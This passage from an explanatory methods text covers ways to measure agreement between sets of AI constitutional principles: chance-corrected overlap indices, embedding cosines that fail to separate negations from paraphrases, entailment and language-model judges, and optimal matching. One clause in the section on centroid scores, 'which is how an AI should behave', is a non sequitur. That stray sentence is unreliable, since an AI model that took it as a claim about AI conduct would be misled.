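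This measure is 0 when two sets share as many principles as two random sets would on average, and 1 when they are identical. Two random sets would share three or more principles about 42% of the time, so the overlap between the full sets is hardly evidence of agreement. The agreement on the six shared statements is better evidence, because two random choices of three statements out of six would match only one time in 20.

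The correction is well established in research on feature selection, the step in machine learning in which an algorithm picks the measurements that a predictive model will use. If slightly different data lead to very different picks, the algorithm is unstable. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, wanted an index with three properties. For sets of a given size, it should rise with the number of shared items. Its limits should not depend on the size of the sets or of the pool, and it should reach its maximum when the sets are identical. It should also have a constant value for random selections. For two sets of k items from the same pool of n, of which r are shared, her index is

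I = (r − k²/n) ÷ (k − k²/n).

Her example has two rankings of ten features. The top threes share two features, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.50 and a corrected index of 0.52. The top nines share eight, so the Jaccard index rises to 0.80, but the corrected index falls to −0.11. Any two selections of nine features out of ten share at least eight, so 0.80 is the lowest possible Jaccard index for selections of that size.

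Kuncheva's index requires sets of equal size. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, wanted a measure that also works when the size varies. Their other requirements are close to Kuncheva's, except that the measure must reach its maximum only when all the sets are identical. None of the 15 existing measures they checked met all five requirements. Jaccard and Dice failed only the requirement to correct for chance. They also worried that, with so many measures available, researchers may come to favour whichever one makes their method look most stable.

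Their measure uses the share of runs that select each item. If M is the number of runs, p the share that select a given item, k̄ the average number of items selected and d the size of the pool,

Φ = 1 − [average over all items of p(1 − p) × M/(M − 1)] ÷ [(k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d)].

If all runs make the same decision about every item, the average is 0 and Φ is 1. If all sets have the same size, Φ equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs of runs. Φ also has confidence intervals, but these are approximations that improve with more runs, so they help little with only two. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale on which values below 0.40 are poor and those above 0.75 are excellent.

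Both measures assume that every run chooses from the same pool, which is exactly what two menus do not provide. The result for the example depends heavily on how a researcher gets around this:

| Assumed pool | Expected shared principles | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| One menu of eight statements | 3.13 | −0.07 |
| One menu of all ten statements | 2.50 | 0.20 |
| Two menus of eight with six in common | 2.34 | 0.25 |
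| Only the six shared statements, three selected each time | 1.50 | 1.00 |

Putting all ten statements into one pool would count g as rejected in the second run, although the formulas would work unchanged. For menus of n₁ and n₂ statements with m in common, and sets of k₁ and k₂ principles, the expected number of shared principles is m × (k₁/n₁) × (k₂/n₂), which gives the 0.25 for the full sets. *Knowledge-based analysis of proteomics data* gives similar advice about overlaps between lists of genes or proteins. The result depends strongly on the assumed "universe", and the most conservative choice is to include only what the experiment measured.

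Even with the right pool, plainly unpopular statements inflate the corrected score, as they do tau. Suppose the organisers added the same ten joke statements to both menus and nobody supported any of them. Both constitutions would stay the same, but random selections would share only 1.23 principles on average, and the corrected score would rise from 0.25 to 0.47. A process with lax moderation can therefore look more stable than one with strict moderation. The correction is useful for comparing sets of different sizes from similar menus, but a baseline from two runs with the same menu is still needed.

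### How the selection rule changes the overlap

The overlap also depends on how the organisers turn votes into a set. In the example, take the support for the six shared statements from the earlier table of endorsement rates, and suppose that g and i had 90% support and h and j had 85%. The same votes then give these results:

| Rule | Principles in each set | Jaccard index | Corrected score | Jaccard index on shared statements |
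|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 85% support | 4 | 0.14 | −0.20 | 0.33 |
| Top five | 5 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| At least 80% support | 6 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| At least 60% support | 8 | 0.60 | undefined | 1.00 |

At the 85% threshold, the two sets share only honesty. Privacy and the rule against racism and sexism crossed the threshold in opposite directions, although support for each changed by only two points. The 60% threshold gives the highest Jaccard index, 0.60, because it accepts everything on both menus. That figure is the overlap between the menus and doesn't reflect how the public voted.

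Larger selections overlap more even if people choose at random. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) derives the expected Jaccard index for two independent selections. If each selection contains a share p of the same pool, the expected index is p/(2 − p). That is 0.05 when each selection contains a tenth of the statements, 0.33 when it contains half and 0.82 when it contains nine tenths. A Jaccard index of 0.40 would therefore be well above chance in the first case but well below it in the last.

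A weak menu can also change which principles make the top five without changing which ones pass a fixed threshold. Suppose menu 2 had two statements with 20% support in place of i and j. Its top five would be a, c, b, e and f, with creativity now included at 61%. On the six shared statements, the Jaccard index with menu 1 would fall from 1.00 to 0.60, although nobody had changed their mind about any of them. With the 80% threshold, both runs would still select a, b, c and e, and the index would stay at 1.00. The threshold is more sensitive to a general fall in support, which shrinks the set it selects but leaves the top five unchanged.

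Under some rules, the threshold depends on the menu. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* describes one, the mean rule, which selects every candidate with more approvals than average. In the original example, average support on each menu is 80.1%, so admitting uncertainty, at 80%, narrowly fails to qualify. The two weak statements would lower the average on menu 2 to 63%, and admitting uncertainty would then be selected there.

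Anyone who repeats the 2023 process with another menu should decide before seeing the results whether to select 95 ideas again or reuse the resulting cut-off of 0.723. They can still report the overlap for other cut-offs. As *Approval-Based Shortlisting* (2020) observes, if a rule always prefers better-supported candidates and never splits a tie, the only choice left is how many to take. A menu of eight statements without ties therefore has only nine possible selections, including the empty one, and they are easy to check.

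Some voting rules try to represent different groups of voters instead of taking the most popular candidates. *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections* (2025) found that in a large majority of the real elections it studied, two committees could share no members and still both meet a basic standard of fairness to groups of like-minded voters. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) found pairs of rules whose winning committees overlapped less than randomly chosen committees. If two teams use different rules as well as different menus, a low overlap may not be due to the menus at all.

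A low overlap also doesn't necessarily mean that either set is wrong. *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity*, a study of gene lists, explains that two lists can have few genes in common even when most of the genes on each are correct, because each experiment misses some of the correct ones. Suppose 100 statements deserve a place in the constitution, and each has a 70% chance of clearing a strict cut-off in any run. Two runs with the same menu would select about 70 each and share about 49. The Jaccard index would be only 0.54, even though every principle in both sets belonged there.

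## Comparing meaning with text embeddings

Matching differently worded principles, such as g and i, by hand would mean reading every possible pair, and the lists of 75 and 58 principles from 2023 form 4,350 pairs. Text embeddings let a computer score the similarity of every pair in seconds. They are good at finding rewordings but much worse at detecting that one principle is the opposite of another.

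### From a statement to a cosine

An embedding model is a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, usually about 1,000 to 4,000. It splits the text into words or parts of words, computes a list for each based on the surrounding words, and combines these lists, for example by averaging. Developers train it on pairs of texts that belong together until the lists for such texts are closer to each other than the lists for unrelated texts.

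The usual measure of closeness for two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) ÷ (|u| × |v|),

where |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a tiny model produces only three numbers per text:

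- h, "refuse to give medical advice": (3, 4, 1)
- j, "give medical advice when asked": (3, 4, −1)
- b, privacy: (4, 0, 1)

For h and j, the products add up to 9 + 16 − 1 = 24. Both embeddings have length √26, so the cosine is 24/26 = 0.92. For h and b, the products add up to 13, and the cosine is 13/(√26 × √17) = 0.62.

In this toy model, the first number represents AI conduct in general, the second represents medicine, and the third is positive if the principle restrains the AI. Principles h and j have opposite third numbers, but this subtracts only 1 from a sum to which the other two numbers contribute 25. The same problem arises in real embeddings, although their individual numbers rarely have such clear meanings. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides an embedding into a part for what the researcher wants to measure and a part for everything else, such as topic,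 style and length. If the second part is much larger, a high cosine mostly means that two texts have the same topic.

Embeddings find agreement that word counts miss. In *Topic Similarities in Rights and Duties across European Constitutions*, Greco and Tagarelli compared what national constitutions say on subjects such as child labour and torture. Cosine similarities based on word counts were generally low, except where countries used almost identical sentences. An embedding model gave the same passages much higher scores and found matches that did not depend on shared words. But the researchers had already grouped the passages by topic, so the high scores don't show that the countries grant the same rights.

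### Scoring two whole sets

A cosine compares two texts, so comparing two sets requires combining many cosines into one score. Suppose the cosines in the running example are 1 for a principle and itself, 0.88 for g and i, 0.92 for h and j, and 0.40 for any other pair. These numbers are invented, but they follow a pattern that real models often produce.

One method is to average the embeddings in each set and take the cosine of the two averages, or centroids. If every embedding has length 1, this equals

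(sum of all cosines between the sets) ÷ √[(sum of all cosines within set 1) × (sum of all cosines within set 2)].

Each set has five principles, so there are 25 cosines between the sets. They add up to 3 + 0.88 + 0.92 + 20 × 0.40 = 12.80. Within each set, each principle has a cosine of 1 with itself and 0.40 with each of the other four, so the 25 cosines add up to 5 + 20 × 0.40 = 13. The centroid score is 12.80/13 = 0.98.

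That looks like near-perfect agreement, but two sets of five unrelated principles would score 10/13 = 0.77. The baseline also rises with the size of the sets. For two sets of n principles, in which any two different principles have cosine s, it is

ns ÷ [1 + (n − 1)s].

If s = 0.40 and each set has 75 principles, two constitutions with no principles in common would score 0.98. Averaging removes most of the differences between the principles and leaves their shared subject, which is how an AI should behave.

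Shared vocabulary can have a similar effect. In *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts*, Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026) used eight models to compare encyclopedia entries on three rival ethical theories. They then edited the entries by twelve rules, which removed passages about the rival theories, headings, citations and names. The centroid score fell in 23 of 24 comparisons. Because they applied the rules together, removing the passages about rival theories may not account for the whole fall. Constitutions may have a similar problem, since a principle that forbids something usually has to name it.

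The other common method finds the closest match in the second set for each principle in the first, then averages the cosines of those pairs. In the example this gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.88 + 0.92)/5 = 0.96. Two unrelated sets would score 0.40, so the best-match score leaves more room to detect differences. In real data, a longer list offers more chances of an accidental match, so this baseline also rises with size, though more slowly.

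The best-match score depends on the direction of the comparison. If the second set had five more principles unrelated to the first, each with a best-match similarity of 0.40, the score from the first set to the second would still be 0.96, but the score from the second to the first would be (4.80 + 5 × 0.40)/10 = 0.68. Researchers should therefore report both directions or their average. Several principles can also share the same closest match, which one-to-one matching prevents.

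### A raw cosine has no fixed meaning

The cosine similarity of embeddings can help to show which of two pairs of principles is closer according to one model, but not how close either pair is. A cosine of 0.7, for example, does not mean that two principles are 70% alike. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the cosines from several embedding models with human ratings of sentence pairs. Most models gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8 to pairs that people had rated as unrelated, or as similar only in topic, while models from the E5 family gave 0.6 to 1. The order of the scores was much more reliable, with an average correlation of about 0.87 with the human ratings. Principles for an AI system all concern the same broad subject, so even unrelated ones will probably score well above zero.

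The score that separates a match from a non-match also varies between models. In *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights*, Alyami and Finlayson (2026) used embeddings to find sentences that express a given folklore motif. The same rule for choosing a cut-off gave 0.25 for one model and 0.77 for another. Even with one model, the cut-off can change with the task. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) needed a cut-off of 0.42 in cosine distance (one minus the cosine) to recognise new material in pairs of sentences, but 0.494 to recognise new books. The second cut-off only just separated a new book, at 0.495, from a French translation of an old one, at 0.494.

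Standard phrases make the scores harder to interpret. In "Choose the response that is most respectful", four of the seven words come from Anthropic's template for its principles. Suppose the template adds the same component to every embedding, with length 1 and at right angles to the rest. A cosine of s then becomes (s + 1)/2. The score for unrelated principles rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and the score for g and i, which are rewordings of each other, rises from 0.88 to 0.94, so the gap between them halves. Real models don't combine phrases this simply, but a shared phrase should usually raise scores too.

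Li and colleagues recommend removing such boilerplate before computing the embeddings. For principles from a public vote, an easy way to do this is to compare the statements people voted on, after removing openings such as "The AI should". Both sets need the same treatment, because a template in only one would probably make them look less alike.

Another partial solution is to rescale the cosine. *The Sound of Absence* (2026), a study of models that match text with sound, uses the formula

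rescaled score = (cosine − cosine of unrelated texts) ÷ (cosine of paraphrases − cosine of unrelated texts).

This gives 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for a paraphrase, which makes scores from different models easier to compare. But in the running example, h and j score (0.92 − 0.40)/(0.88 − 0.40) = 1.08, which would make them more alike than a text and its paraphrase. The study found the same pattern in real models, where a text and its negation scored 1.05 to 1.07.

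### When one principle reverses another

Suppose a researcher pairs each principle in the example with the closest one in the other set and counts the pair as shared if both are on the same subject. This pairs "refuse to give medical advice" with "give medical advice when asked". All five principles in each set then have a match, so the Jaccard index is 1.00, compared with 0.43 when only identical wording counts. A person who read the principles would find one contradiction and four agreements among six distinct principles, which gives an index of 0.67. The score of 1.00 is an example of false stability, a high score for outcomes that differ in a way that matters.

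One cause is that embedding models infer what words mean from their contexts, as Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, and opposites occur in similar contexts. For example, people use much the same vocabulary to discuss giving medical advice and refusing to give it.

Cao tested how much this matters by using a program to negate the first sentence in each pair, for example by turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". The test checked whether the models placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to the other sentence in the pair. When people had rated the two original sentences as very dissimilar, the negation was closer in 99% of cases. This is not clearly an error, because a sentence and its negation at least share a topic. The result for close paraphrases is more worrying, because the paraphrase was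 closer than the negation in only 77% of cases.

For example, people rated the similarity of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 out of 1. One model's embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.82 for this pair but 0.94 for the first sentence and its negation. The negation scored higher than the paraphrase in eight of the nine models Cao lists for this example and tied in the ninth.

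Kersting and colleagues give an even simpler example, a 44-word sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. One example from one model doesn't show how often a negation scores closer than a rewording, but it suggests that long principles need particular care, since a single "not" is a small part of a long text.

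### Controlling for word overlap

A negation usually adds or changes a word or two and keeps the rest, while a paraphrase replaces most of the words. Frias (2026) argues in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that comparing natural examples of the two therefore exaggerates how badly embeddings represent negation. In the texts Frias examined, word overlap with the original (the Jaccard index of distinct words) was about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full rewordings. A score based only on shared words would rate the reversal as closer to the original every time. Cao's test has the same weakness, because the program that produced the negations kept nearly all the words.

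To separate wording from meaning, Frias built four variants of each of 20 texts:

- the same meaning in similar words
- the same meaning in different words
- the opposite meaning in similar words
- the opposite meaning in different words

This produced 80 pairs for two tasks. Frias scored the pairs with nine configurations of seven embedding models and reported the results as AUROC, the probability that a random pair with the same meaning scores higher than a random pair with opposite meanings. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the pair with opposite meanings always scores higher.

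| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Opposites in similar words against rewordings in different words | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Same against opposite meaning, with word overlap held equal | 0.44 to 0.82 |
| The same comparison for high-overlap pairs only, two best configurations | 0.79 to 0.90 |

Much of the apparent insensitivity to meaning was therefore caused by the test. With equal word overlap, the typical configuration ranked the pairs correctly about three times in four. That is still a serious error rate, and even the two best configurations got between one in ten and one in five wrong. All nine distinguished similar from different wording almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.975. The sample had only ten pairs for each combination of task, wording and meaning, and one annotator labelled them. Only eight of the 18 comparisons at high word overlap were clearly better than chance.

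Further evidence suggests that the embeddings contain information about negation but that it has little effect on the cosine. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), a study of models that match text with images, found that adding "not" to a text moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. If the embeddings with and without "not" have the same length, a shift of that size still leaves a cosine of 0.95.

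The controlled result is useful for choosing a model, but a researcher comparing two menus will mostly have natural pairs. Embeddings perform worst when opposing principles share many words and agreeing principles share few, as in the running example. The opposites h and j share three of their seven distinct words, an overlap of 0.43, while g and i, which agree, share only the word "political" out of twelve, or 0.08.

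Frias also tested a working software check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It missed all 56 harmful changes, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which had a cosine similarity of 0.96. It also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so part of the problem was that its cut-off, a cosine similarity of 0.60, was too low to flag anything. But no other cut-off would have done much better. Even when Frias chose the cut-off using the test data, the average of the accuracy on changed and unchanged instructions was at most 0.58, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

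The check performed close to chance at ranking plain negations, and worse on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should". Such changes matter for constitutions too, since "The AI must protect privacy" and "The AI should protect privacy" could lead to different decisions when privacy conflicts with another principle.

### Choosing a threshold

To count shared principles with embeddings, a researcher has to decide how high a cosine must be before two principles count as the same. With the invented cosines, the count depends heavily on this choice:

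| Minimum cosine | Matching principles | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | a, b, c | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | a, b, c, and h with j | 0.67 |
| 0.85 | a, b, c, h with j, and g with i | 1.00 |

The middle row gives the same 0.67 as a careful reading only because it counts the contradiction as a match and leaves out the real rewording. No threshold can accept g and i while rejecting h and j, because h and j have the higher cosine. A plausible total therefore doesn't show that a threshold works, and the researcher has to check the pairs.

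*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) used thresholds to build a constitution. Its method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses a language model to extract candidate principles from people's stated values and their reasons for preferring one chatbot response to another, then computes embeddings and groups similar candidates. The researchers used a "similarity threshold" of 0.42 for the principles drawn from people's reasons, and later a "lower similarity threshold of 0.3" to merge only near-identical principles.

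The thresholds of 0.42 and 0.3 make sense as cosine distances. A maximum distance of 0.42 is a minimum cosine similarity of 0.58, and a maximum distance of 0.3 is a minimum similarity of 0.70, so the lower threshold is stricter and merges fewer principles. If the thresholds were similarities, the lower one would merge more. Standard software for this kind of grouping also usually takes a distance as its threshold.

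The final constitution offers some further support. It has only ten principles, but two of them are "Consistently offers factual and accurate information" and "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone". A minimum cosine of 0.3 would probably have merged these if both went through the same merging step. Bell and colleagues don't state the scale, so anyone who wants to reuse their thresholds should check the code first. Mistakenly using a minimum cosine of 0.3 in the running example would make every principle match every other, because even unrelated ones score 0.40.

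Bell and colleagues also say that the choice of embedding model is not critical as long as the models perform comparably. The choice may not be critical to the groups a model can produce, but a different model would probably need a different threshold, given the range of 0.25 to 0.77 in the folklore study.

Merging candidates before a vote can also hide disagreement. If the candidates included both h and j, which have a cosine of 0.92, either threshold would allow them into the same group. In Grounded Constitutional AI, a language model summarises up to five of the most central principles in each group into a single principle. The public might therefore never choose between refusing and giving medical advice, and no later comparison of the outcomes would reveal this.

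### Remedies

Some embedding models accept an instruction along with the text, so a researcher could ask for principles that support a given one. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested three such models by asking for arguments for or against a claim. With the best, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the results were about the right claim but on the wrong side. Further training on arguments from both sides reduced this to 2%, but it also made the model less sensitive to the topic. On another set of arguments, the share of results with the right stance but about the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. More varied training examples reduced this side effect but did not remove it.

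Truong and colleagues retrained an embedding model on sentences with many kinds of negation and hedging. Retraining lowered the cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39, and raised the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" from 0.78 to 0.85. The model's average score on general language tasks fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but its score for grouping texts by topic fell from 43.7 to 36.9. The drop in the grouping score matters here because a researcher needs the model to find principles on the same subject before checking whether they agree.

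Cao proposes a method that takes less computation and gives more weight to the numbers in an embedding that best distinguish paraphrases from negations. It raised the share of correctly identified paraphrases from 77% to 82% but lowered the correlation with human ratings by about one percentage point. The original embeddings can still be used to find principles on the same topic.

Entailment models are a more direct way to detect contradictions. They take two sentences as input and estimate whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. An ideal entailment model would accept g and i and reject h and j. But in Frias's audit, an entailment model with an AUROC of 0.83 on one set of texts had only 0.53 on a separately written set. The second set had just 40 rewrites, so the estimate is imprecise, but it gives no reason to trust such a model without testing it. Processing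 both texts together isn't enough by itself. Sparacino and colleagues used a model that does this to reorder their search results, and the share on the wrong side fell only from 39.7% to 38.5%.

Researchers should calibrate whichever model they use on pairs that people have labelled. To compare two constitutions, they could use embeddings to find the three closest developer-written principles for each of the 75 public ones. This reduces 4,350 pairs to 225, few enough for two people to label independently as equivalent, partly overlapping, contradictory or unrelated. They should also label a random sample of the remaining pairs to estimate how many matches the shortlist missed.

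If the researcher labels only some of the pairs and uses them to set a threshold for the rest, they need to set aside other labelled pairs to test it. These should include principles from both menus. Frias fitted a rule that combined the cosine with word overlap. Its accuracy was 0.75 on the texts used to fit it but only 0.53 on texts from a separate source. A threshold that works for one group's statements may likewise fail for another's.

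## Matching principles one by one

To compare two sets of principles one principle at a time, a researcher has to decide which pairs of principles count as the same, and then how to turn those pairs into a score for the whole sets. The comparison of the two constitutions from 2023 describes how its researchers made the first decision but not the second, so its result is compatible with several quite different scores.

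### How the 2023 comparison reached 50%

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang and colleagues compared the 75 public principles with the 58 developer-written ones by hand. Working independently, they summarised each principle in one or two words, such as "objectivity", and looked for overlaps. They then discussed the edge cases until they agreed. For example, they judged one pair a borderline match because both principles are about avoiding harassment. The public principle opposes responses that users might view as sexual harassment, and the developer-written one favours the response that is "least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful".

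Their examples give some idea of how strictly they matched principles. They matched the public principle on invading privacy with a developer-written one on revealing personal or confidential information, although someone can invade a person's privacy without revealing anything. They found no close match for the public principles on creativity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, or for the developer-written principle against medical advice.

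In total, they counted "roughly 50% overlap in concepts" without specifying what the 50% is a share of. If each principle can have only one partner, the possible readings give these results:

| Reading | Shared principles | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording only | 1 | 0.008 |
| Half of the 58 developer-written principles | 29 | 0.28 |
| Half of the 75 public principles | 37 or 38 | 0.39 |
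| 50% is itself the Jaccard index | about 44 | 0.50 |

The only principle with identical wording in both lists is "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". Anthropic published the public constitution with the overlapping entries in bold, which suggests the researchers measured overlap as a share of its 75 principles. But "overlap in concepts" could also mean the share of summary words the two lists had in common.

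Short summaries can also hide disagreement. A coder might well summarise both rules on medical advice in the running example as "medical advice". Someone who compared only the summaries would then count the rules as a match, as an embedding model might.

### Agreement between coders

Huang and colleagues do not report how often they agreed before discussing the edge cases. That figure would help readers judge how much of the result depended on who did the coding, which a consensus doesn't show.

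The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa. It applies the earlier correction for chance, (observed − expected) ÷ (maximum − expected), to the share of decisions on which the coders agree, so the maximum is 1.

Suppose two coders decide which of the 75 public principles have a match in the other list. They agree on 30 that do and 30 that don't. The first coder finds a match for seven others, and the second for a different eight. They therefore agree on 60 of the 75 principles, or 80%. Coders who guessed at the same rates would agree on 50%, so kappa is 0.60. The first coder would report an overlap of 49% and the second 51%, even though they disagree on a fifth of the principles.

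Percentage agreement is even less informative if the coders judge every possible pair, because most of the 4,350 pairs are plainly unrelated. If each coder marks 40 pairs as matches and they have only 20 in common, they still agree on 99% of all pairs, while kappa is 0.50.

Coders who write free-text summaries can also agree in different words. Suppose one coder summarises three principles as "objectivity", "privacy" and "kindness", and another writes "impartiality", "privacy" and "politeness". Only "privacy" matches exactly, so kappa is 0.25. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates kappa from an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely two summaries are to mean the same thing. Say the estimate is 0.9 for objectivity and impartiality, 1 for privacy, 0.7 for kindness and politeness, and 0.1 for every other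 pair. The observed agreement is the average of the first three numbers, 0.87. The expected agreement is the average over all nine pairs, 0.36, and kappa rises to 0.79.

They tested this on medical vocabularies that list several synonyms for each term. They replaced terms with random synonyms and swapped a known share for different terms, so they knew what kappa should be. Nearly all the measures were less accurate when the true agreement was high. This is a drawback for anyone who hopes to show that a process is stable, because a stable process should produce high agreement.

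### Language-model judges and entailment tests

A language model can judge all 4,350 pairs, but what it counts as a match depends partly on the wording of the prompt. *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (2025) lists several prompts, written by a Llama model, for deciding whether two statements match. One requires only that the statements describe "the same event, topic, situation, or issue", so the two rules on medical advice would match. Another excludes contradictory information and different perspectives on the same issue, so the two rules would not match. Researchers who report a model's judgments should therefore publish the prompt.

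Models may also understand the same principle differently. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) asked six language models which of two chatbot responses a given principle favoured. When two models agreed that the principle applied, they chose the same response about 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When the same model judged repeatedly, it agreed with itself about 81% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about matching, because the models were applying principles rather than comparing them. Still, two models that disagree about what "be respectful" requires may also disagree about which other principles require the same.

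An entailment test sets a more explicit standard. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) treats two texts as equivalent if each follows from the other. "Be honest" follows from "be honest and polite", but the reverse is not true, so these two principles fail the test. Wullschleger and colleagues use a graded version:

equivalence = √[P(b follows from a) × P(a follows from b)].

If a model gives probabilities of 0.98 and 0.10 for the two directions, the equivalence score is 0.31. *Semantic Uncertainty* acknowledges that its test sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the test can break the triangle inequality and does not always produce a unique set of groups.

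None of these methods is clearly the best. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared embeddings with two-way entailment, judged by either a language model or a dedicated entailment model. It scored each method by how well it reproduced a person's groupings of equivalent answers, and no method came first on every measure.

Wullschleger and colleagues found larger differences between methods when they made the task harder by replacing terms with close relatives, such as a more general version of the same disease, instead of random terms. This considerably increased the error of embeddings but hardly affected most of the other methods on short terms. On definitions of one to three sentences, which are closer in length to a principle, one of the two entailment models had similar trouble. The language models were more stable but roughly a thousand times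 slower than embeddings. Speed matters little when comparing two constitutions, because testing every pair in both directions takes only 8,700 questions.

The way a researcher reads the model's answer can matter as much as the choice of model. Wullschleger and colleagues also used real chest X-rays that radiologists had both described and labelled from a fixed list. When they took the probability that two descriptions were equivalent from the text of one language model's answer, the resulting kappa was off by 0.06 on average. When they instead used the probabilities the same model assigned to the words "yes" and "no", the error was 0.34, nearly as high as the 0.38 for exact matching. With another model and a set of skin images, the probabilities written in the answer did worse, with an error of 0.14 against 0.005 for the yes/no probabilities. These were small models with their reasoning switched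 off, and current ones may well be more consistent. But calibration on labelled pairs should cover the whole procedure, including how the researcher reads the answer.

### Greedy and optimal assignment

Once every pair has a score, the researcher has to choose partners. In a one-to-one matching, each principle has at most one. Suppose that a judge gives these scores to two short sets:

| | y₁. tell the truth | y₂. be courteous |
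|---|---|---|
| x₁. be honest and polite | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| x₂. do not mislead users | 0.80 | 0.30 |

A greedy method takes the best pair first, x₁ with y₁, which leaves x₂ with y₂ at 0.30 and gives a mean of 0.60. An optimal assignment, the matching with the highest total, pairs x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁, for a mean of 0.825. The greedy method scores lower because it uses the two-part principle to match honesty, which x₂ also covers, leaving nothing to match courtesy.

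The Hungarian algorithm finds the optimal assignment without trying every combination. For lists of 75 and 58 it takes on the order of 75³, or about 420,000, steps, which take a computer almost no time. Wullschleger and colleagues give an example in which the optimal mean is 0.84 and the greedy one 0.80, but they found no noticeable difference between the methods in a brief test on their data. Their artificial sets contained only two to five labels each. Long constitutions with many similar principles probably give a greedy method more chances to go wrong, and the optimal method is so fast that there is no reason to avoid it.

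The assignment with the highest total score can contain fewer good matches than another assignment. For example, if a match requires a score of at least 0.88, the optimal assignment above contains no matches, while the greedy one contains x₁ with y₁. A researcher who wants to count matches should therefore change each score to 1 if it meets the threshold and 0 if it doesn't before running the algorithm. *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026), a study of how well language models predict the limitations of research papers, does this in a separate matching used to count exact matches.

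An example from the same study shows how much the denominator can change the score for a single matching. Three predictions are matched with three of four real limitations, at scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 1.8. Dividing by the four real limitations gives 0.45, and dividing by the three predictions gives 0.60. Counting only the exact match gives 1/4 = 0.25. Wullschleger and colleagues divide twice the total by the combined length of the lists, as in the Dice coefficient, which would give 3.6/7 = 0.51. The equivalent of the Jaccard index is 1.8/(7 − 1.8) = 0.35.

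An optimal assignment also gives every principle in the shorter list a partner, even if nothing in the other list resembles it. The researcher can avoid this by setting a minimum score for a match.

### Coverage in each direction

A list's coverage is the share of its principles that have a match in the other list. Unlike one-to-one matching, coverage can allow several principles to share a match. This matters for the 2023 constitutions because the developer-written one has three similar principles, which are for choosing the response that is, respectively, less of a threat to humanity, less existentially risky for the human race, and less risky for humanity in the long run. The public constitution has one principle on threats to humanity.

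If a judge counts all of these as the same idea, each constitution fully covers the other on this subject. A one-to-one matching gives only one pair and leaves two developer-written principles unmatched, so the Jaccard index for the subject is 1/3. Coverage is the better measure of whether one constitution leaves out something the other requires. The one-to-one score also reflects how often each constitution repeats an idea, which can matter in training.

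Like the best-match score for embeddings, coverage depends on the direction of the comparison. *SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-written X-ray reports, compares two ways to combine the two directions. It treats each report as an unordered set of sentences. The Chamfer distance averages the distances from each report's sentences to their nearest counterparts in the other report, then averages the two results. The Hausdorff distance takes only the largest of these distances, so a single sentence without a close counterpart can determine the result.

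Suppose a human judge compares the two sets in the running example, giving a principle a distance of 0 if the other set contains an equivalent and 1 if it doesn't. Honesty, privacy, the rule against racism and sexism, and balanced political information get 0, while both rules on medical advice get 1. The Chamfer distance is 0.20 and the Hausdorff distance is 1. If the sets had 75 principles each and still differed only on medical advice, the Chamfer distance would fall to 0.013, while the Hausdorff distance would stay at 1. The Hausdorff distance would reveal a single serious omission in a long constitution, but it is nearly useless for comparing degrees of agreement, because almost any two long lists will differ somewhere.

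### Splitting and merging principles

One team might write "be honest and polite" as a single principle, while another writes "be honest" and "be polite". The two versions have the same content, but their Jaccard index depends on the rule for matching:

- If two principles match only when each follows from the other, there are no matches and the index is 0.
- If the combined principle can match one of its parts, there is one match among two distinct principles and the index is 0.50.
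- If the researcher first splits the combined principle, there are two matches out of two and the index is 1.

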